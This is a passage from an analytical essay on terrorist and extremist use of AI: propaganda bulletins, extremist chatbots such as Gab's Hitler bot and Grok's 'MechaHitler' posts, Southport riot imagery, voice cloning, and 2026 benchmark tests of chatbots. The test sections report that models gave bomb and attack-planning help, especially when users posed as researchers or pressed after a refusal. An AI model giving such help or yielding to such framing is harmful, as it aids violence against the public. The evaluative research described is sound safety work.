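A weakness of Hadley's distinction is that almost anything can count as accelerating an existing activity. The internet first gave terrorists a faster way to distribute statements, and no single step after that need have looked revolutionary. As Broekaert and Clarke point out, jihadists began with static websites and adopted other online tools gradually, and much of their recruitment now depends on the internet.

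Cheaper production matters partly because it changes who can make propaganda. Katz argued that one person with AI tools could do in hours what used to take teams of writers, editors, translators and designers weeks or months. Governments have spent years targeting such teams, and Western military attacks shut down the Islamic State media division that made its best-known recruitment videos. Losing skilled people can do lasting damage. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the group's car bombs deteriorated towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. If a lone supporter with an app can replace a media team, AI makes killing or arresting propagandists much less effective without changing what the videos contain.

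Using an AI presenter also removes the risk that a human newsreader will be identified and arrested. Supporters praised the Khurasan TV format because they could circulate it "without security concerns".

Translation could have a larger effect. Suppose Islamic State wants to publish a daily bulletin in ten languages. If each volunteer can translate one bulletin a day, the group needs ten volunteers, including some who know languages few supporters speak. With machine translation, one person might produce all ten versions in an evening. Speakers of languages the group had neglected would gain the most. Khurasan TV's viewers were already asking for bulletins in Urdu and Persian, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has documented a supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread English translations of Islamic State propaganda.

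Terrorist groups also need very few converts. If one viewer in a million attempted an attack (an invented rate), a video with 100,000 viewers would probably produce no attackers, while a series with five million would produce about five. This example shows why Broekaert and Clarke take small gains seriously despite finding little sign of extra recruitment so far. Danielle Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* that AI could expose many more people to propaganda and shorten the time between radicalisation and action, which they say has been falling for 25 years.

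This argument holds only if more videos reach more people. Glazzard and his co-authors doubt that they will, because everyone else can now produce more content too, and attention is scarce. Someone who already spends an hour a day watching jihadist material still has only that hour, even if supporters make ten times as many videos. Glazzard and his co-authors also warn that followers may regard machine-made material as inauthentic. Both objections are weaker for people outside the existing audience, such as a Pashto speaker who could not read Amaq's Arabic, or a teenager who would never have opened *al-Naba* but watches cartoons on TikTok.

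AI may plausibly have changed the threat, particularly through translation, but this is unproven. To find out, researchers would need to know who watched the AI material, whether they had seen jihadist propaganda before and what they did afterwards.

### The neglected basics

Hadley criticised the attention given to AI, saying "the basics have been forgotten". His group was tracking 400 websites that it judged were almost certainly owned or controlled by designated terrorist organisations. He said the sites held terabytes of freely accessible material and that very little was being done about them. He also objected to the obvious terrorist content on major social media platforms.

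News Harvest supports Hadley's point. Islamic State supporters had been using Rocket.Chat as a refuge since 2019, so Hisad had an audience before he generated any video. He took his scripts from official outlets that anyone in that network could read. One of Borgonovo's main recommendations was to target the Nashir channels, which distribute official Islamic State news and are a bottleneck for the whole network. Disrupting them would hinder both people who make AI bulletins and people who repost the originals.

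But even basic steps like removing propaganda can be difficult. A Rocket.Chat spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the company could not take the messages down because it did not host them. Terrorist-run websites are also hard to remove because social media companies cannot delete them, so somebody has to persuade or compel the firms that keep them online to take them down.

Enforcement can also make AI more useful to supporters. After the Moscow attack, Telegram shut down many long-standing pro-Islamic State accounts. Thakkar and Speckhard found that supporters responded by disguising propaganda as impartial news, and one creator urged others to avoid "banned words that draw unwanted attention". The neutral language of Khurasan TV was part of this effort. Hadley is right that ordinary moderation deserves more attention, but as it improves, platforms will probably face more propaganda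 disguised in this way.

Platforms show little sign of having taken his advice. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders*, an article on ISD's research, blames the success of the group's online propaganda on social media companies that have "gutted" their moderation. Glazzard and his co-authors add that money and time spent countering AI-enabled terrorism are unavailable for other counterterrorism work. Cosgrove and her co-authors fear much more from AI than Hadley had seen by 2025, but they still want governments to concentrate on limiting access to terrorist content, which is close to what he was asking for.

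## Extremist chatbots, automated accounts and cloned voices, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, was offering users AI chatbots that imitated characters including Adolf Hitler. According to CREST, researchers had seen Gab's AI produce Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories. That February Hadley told The Times that the potential weaponisation of chatbots was "well under way" and presented "a clear security threat". Tech Against Terrorism reproduced the remark in *Hitler chatbot ‘a clear security threat’ amid radicalisation fears*. Its *Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* reproduces a second comment, in which he called the weaponisation "not just a possibility but a reality". He asked for "robust content moderation in generative AI, bolstered by comprehensive legislation".

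### When the platform builds the chatbot

Tech Against Terrorism's alerts depend on the host of a file being willing to remove it. Gab, however, had built the chatbots itself. Operators generally steer a chatbot by giving the model hidden instructions before each conversation. If those instructions tell it to deny the Holocaust, the owner intended the denial, and alerting the owner achieves nothing.

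There is also very little content to remove. If 1,000 people ask the Hitler bot the same question, it writes 1,000 slightly different answers in private conversations that no analyst can see. Deleting one answer doesn't affect the others, and hash-sharing fails because the answers may all differ. Only changing the bot's instructions or shutting it down would stop it. Gab could do either. If it doesn't, the pressure has to come from a company that supplies Gab with models or hosting, or from the law, so Hadley's call for legislation did at least fit the problem.

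Gab defended its chatbots on free-speech grounds. That is a serious objection to legislation in the United States, where Holocaust denial is legal, but a much weaker one in Germany, where it is a crime. It has no bearing on whether the bots were dangerous. An analyst at RAND Europe, a research institute, challenged Hadley more directly, having seen little evidence that extremists were using such tools in a coordinated way on a large scale.

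The analyst had the stronger argument in 2024. Hadley established that a racist chatbot existed and described what such tools "can" do, but he named nobody whom one had radicalised. His later remarks were also more cautious. In July 2026 he told a German broadcaster it was "only a matter of time" before chatbots became a significant part of youth radicalisation, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaponisation was already well under way two years earlier.

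His case for regulating chatbots themselves has held up better. CREST recounts that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". X could delete the posts because they were public. But X is one of the world's largest platforms, and here again the platform's owner had supplied the chatbot.

### The Southport posters

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False rumours that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and anti-immigration riots followed in several towns.

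Tech Against Terrorism traced a TikTok account that had no history before the attack and then began posting AI-generated protest posters. The posters quickly reached 57,000 views, which the group linked to coordinated amplification by automated accounts. The article, listed among Tech Against Terrorism's press clippings, credits the finding to the group and not to its director.

It is reasonable to suspect bots, but the published facts do not prove that they were used. TikTok regularly shows people videos from accounts they don't know, so a new account can reach tens of thousands of people without bots when the whole country is following a story. If bots did inflate the count of 57,000 views, the posters reached fewer people than that figure implies.

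Less than three hours after the murders, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated picture of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress outside Parliament, beside a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. According to CREST, it drew about 900,000 views, almost sixteen times as many as the TikTok posters. An anti-immigration Facebook group used an AI image of a large crowd to advertise a rally in Middlesbrough.

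Anyone with design software could have made these pictures by hand, as agitators did long before 2024. AI mainly saved time, which matters more after an attack than for a monthly magazine, because rumours spread in the hours before the police release many facts. None of the material came from a designated terrorist group, so Tech Against Terrorism's alert platform, the TCAP, would not normally have covered it.

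### Cloned voices and audiobooks

After Southport, someone used Suno, a commercial music generator, to make a xenophobic song called "Southport Saga", in which a synthetic voice sang "hunt them down somehow".

Neo-Nazis have gone further with voice cloning, in which software learns the sound of a person's voice from recordings and can then read any text in that voice. Hitler left many hours of recordings, all in German. Propagandists have translated his speeches and used a clone of his voice to deliver them in English. They have also used AI narration to turn extremist books into audiobooks.

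Reporters have quoted Hadley's colleague Lucas Webber on this subject. Hadley himself does not seem to have commented on it.

ADF Magazine describes voice cloning mainly as a way to make celebrities and politicians appear to say things they never said. The Hitler recordings work differently, because hardly any listener can believe that Hitler gave the speech in English. Cloning instead makes the material more accessible, since someone who would never read a translated speech, or a long and badly written neo-Nazi book, may listen to one while driving or playing a game.

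This makes the labels that companies have begun to put on AI-generated material, such as Meta's "Imagined with AI", less useful. People can learn from a label that a politician never said something, but those listening to Hitler speak English already know the audio is artificial. A platform therefore has to decide whether the speech itself breaks its rules. Existing hashes are little help, because the new audio file will not match the German recording or the book's text.

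### Two forecasts about AI agents

In his July 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, Hadley said that AI had changed little, then described how AI agents could let someone run a "distributed network of 10,000 social media profiles" that posted automatically. He thought terrorists' use of agents to create tens of thousands of accounts was "not so far away", and hoped the major platforms would be a few steps ahead.

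Networks of fake accounts existed long before AI agents, but a platform can easily detect and remove 10,000 accounts together if they all post the same sentence. An agent could give each account its own personality and different posts, and open new accounts as the platform closed the old ones. The person running it would not need a large staff or much technical skill.

The 2026 research on jihadists' AI propaganda describes no extremist network of that kind and size. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's TikTok study, which found a large audience for jihadist AI videos, involved 71 accounts. This is only weak evidence against Hadley, because a good network of fake people would be hard to recognise and he set no deadline. But the study suggests that supporters can reach millions of viewers without such a network.

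Hadley gave a rough date for his second forecast, saying that "in a few months' time, it might be possible" for an AI agent to find and buy bomb-making materials for a terrorist. Newsweek published the forecast on 19 September 2025, and House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Pfluger’s ‘GenAI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act’ in Newsweek* (2025) reproduces the article. He said agents would "all of a sudden" do work that otherwise took hundreds of hours, and he worried that many AI companies were not really thinking about such risks.

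The warning was useful to the committee, whose counterterrorism subcommittee chairman, August Pfluger, was promoting a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year. The article's headline was about how Islamic State "could" use AI to plan an attack, and the article also reported that images and videos still made up the vast majority of AI content associated with the group.

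Hadley was probably right about the software. Consumer agents that could shop online were already available in 2025, and whether they would buy dangerous goods depends more on their safeguards than on their abilities. But sellers of regulated chemicals would still have to check their customers, and a delivery would still leave a payment record and an address. The plots that researchers documented by late 2026 mostly involved people asking chatbots questions. None of the published accounts describes an agent buying the materials for an attack.

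### The July 2026 tests of chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism then began measuring how much AI models would help a terrorist. On 1 July 2026 it launched a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, at the United Nations in New York. The main finding of its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) was that about a third of the answers from 27 models gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search would easily provide.

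In *Guardrails Under Test*, a signed commentary, Hadley (2026) explains that his team listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. The testers worded each request in three ways, with the user admitting to wanting to cause harm, giving no reason, or claiming to be a researcher. They tried each version once on every model, in English, with no follow-up questions.

The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of answers, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that admitted a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research.

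To measure uplift, the team had an agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded the difference between that material and the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate and usable instructions. This comparison sensibly addresses the objection that everything is already on the internet, though the result depends on how well the agent searched and how strictly the graders marked.

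The headline figure is a third of answers, but DW wrote that about one-third of chatbots might help extremists. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a later study from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, repeated the mistake. More than half the models gave at least one dangerous answer, which is worse than DW's wording suggests, but most models refused most of the time.

The 32 per cent figure is also an average across models, which people do not use equally. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while most of the public uses a few closed products. Two were altered versions whose safeguards outsiders had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model faced the same number of questions, leaving those two out would cut the average to roughly 27 per cent. The nearly 2,500 answers average about 90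 per model, or some 30 requests in three forms, which is weak evidence for ranking models with close scores.

Hadley treats the results as a minimum because a real user could rephrase a question or keep pressing, and he is right about that. But the test may overstate what actual terrorists could do, because nobody checked whether an untrained person could act on the answers.

In the press release he said that many models had "handed over meaningful help towards making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack". The models did best on explosives, refusing about 80 per cent of questions. They did much worse on less obvious subjects, complying with about two-thirds of requests on operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. That result is only partly relevant to his Newsweek forecast, because the testers asked for written help and gave no model the tools to carry out a task.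 The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent would make a purchase.

Two later tests had similar results. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported that three in five of more than 130 models had failed an expanded test. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Because this standard was stricter than the one used in July, the result does not show that models had become worse since then. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the following month a US government watchdog got attack-planning information from four leading chatbots after they had first refused. This finding is valuable because the watchdog, unlike Tech Against Terrorism, is not offering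 to help developers build better tests.

### From test answers to real plots

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of publicly known cases where terrorists, violent extremists and mass attackers used AI as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These deaths occurred in attacks where somebody had used AI, but the total does not show how many of the victims would have survived without it.

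McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reported the group's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the Delhi explosion of November 2025. The finding does not show that the cell learned anything it needed from ChatGPT. In other cases, AI had little to do with the violence itself. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland in May 2025, for example, had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto.

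In September 2025, Wells concluded for GNET that no public case showed AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. The evidence has grown since then. ICCT's researchers analysed twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that chatbots had supported. Cambridge University researchers interviewed members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using several leading chatbots to plan attacks, improve explosives and repair weapons. ICCT reports that the militants said they "use it a lot". The militants may overrate the help in their own accounts, but they belong to an organised, armed group.

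Hadley conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that AI makes finding it faster and easier, and that a "bomb-making coach" differs from a manual. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, said Islamic State members in conflict zones used to guide attackers abroad through social media, and that lone attackers now turn to chatbots for some of that support. Chatbots are available at any hour, including to people with no terrorist contacts.

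Dass nevertheless doubted that AI would make attacks more successful or much more numerous, but expected more attacks to involve it in some way. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw no clear evidence that AI was creating more terrorists. She thought it might move some people towards violence faster by validating their grievances. This effect is close to the one Hadley worries about most, and counting forbidden answers does not measure it.

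Hadley's fullest reply to the sceptics concerns altered open-weight models. In *Guardrails Under Test* he accepted nearly all of the argument by Glazzard and his co-authors that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. But he argued that a downloaded model without safeguards fits that description almost perfectly, because no company can monitor its users or cut them off. By October he went further, saying that the loss of control over AI had "already happened" and that nobody had noticed.

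Hadley's group counted more than 29,000 pages advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models it had tested. That finding presumably concerns the altered models, since the group had already linked ChatGPT to the Delhi cell. So far, known plotters have mostly used the same commercial chatbots as everyone else, and the companies that run those chatbots can still see what the plotters ask and close their accounts.
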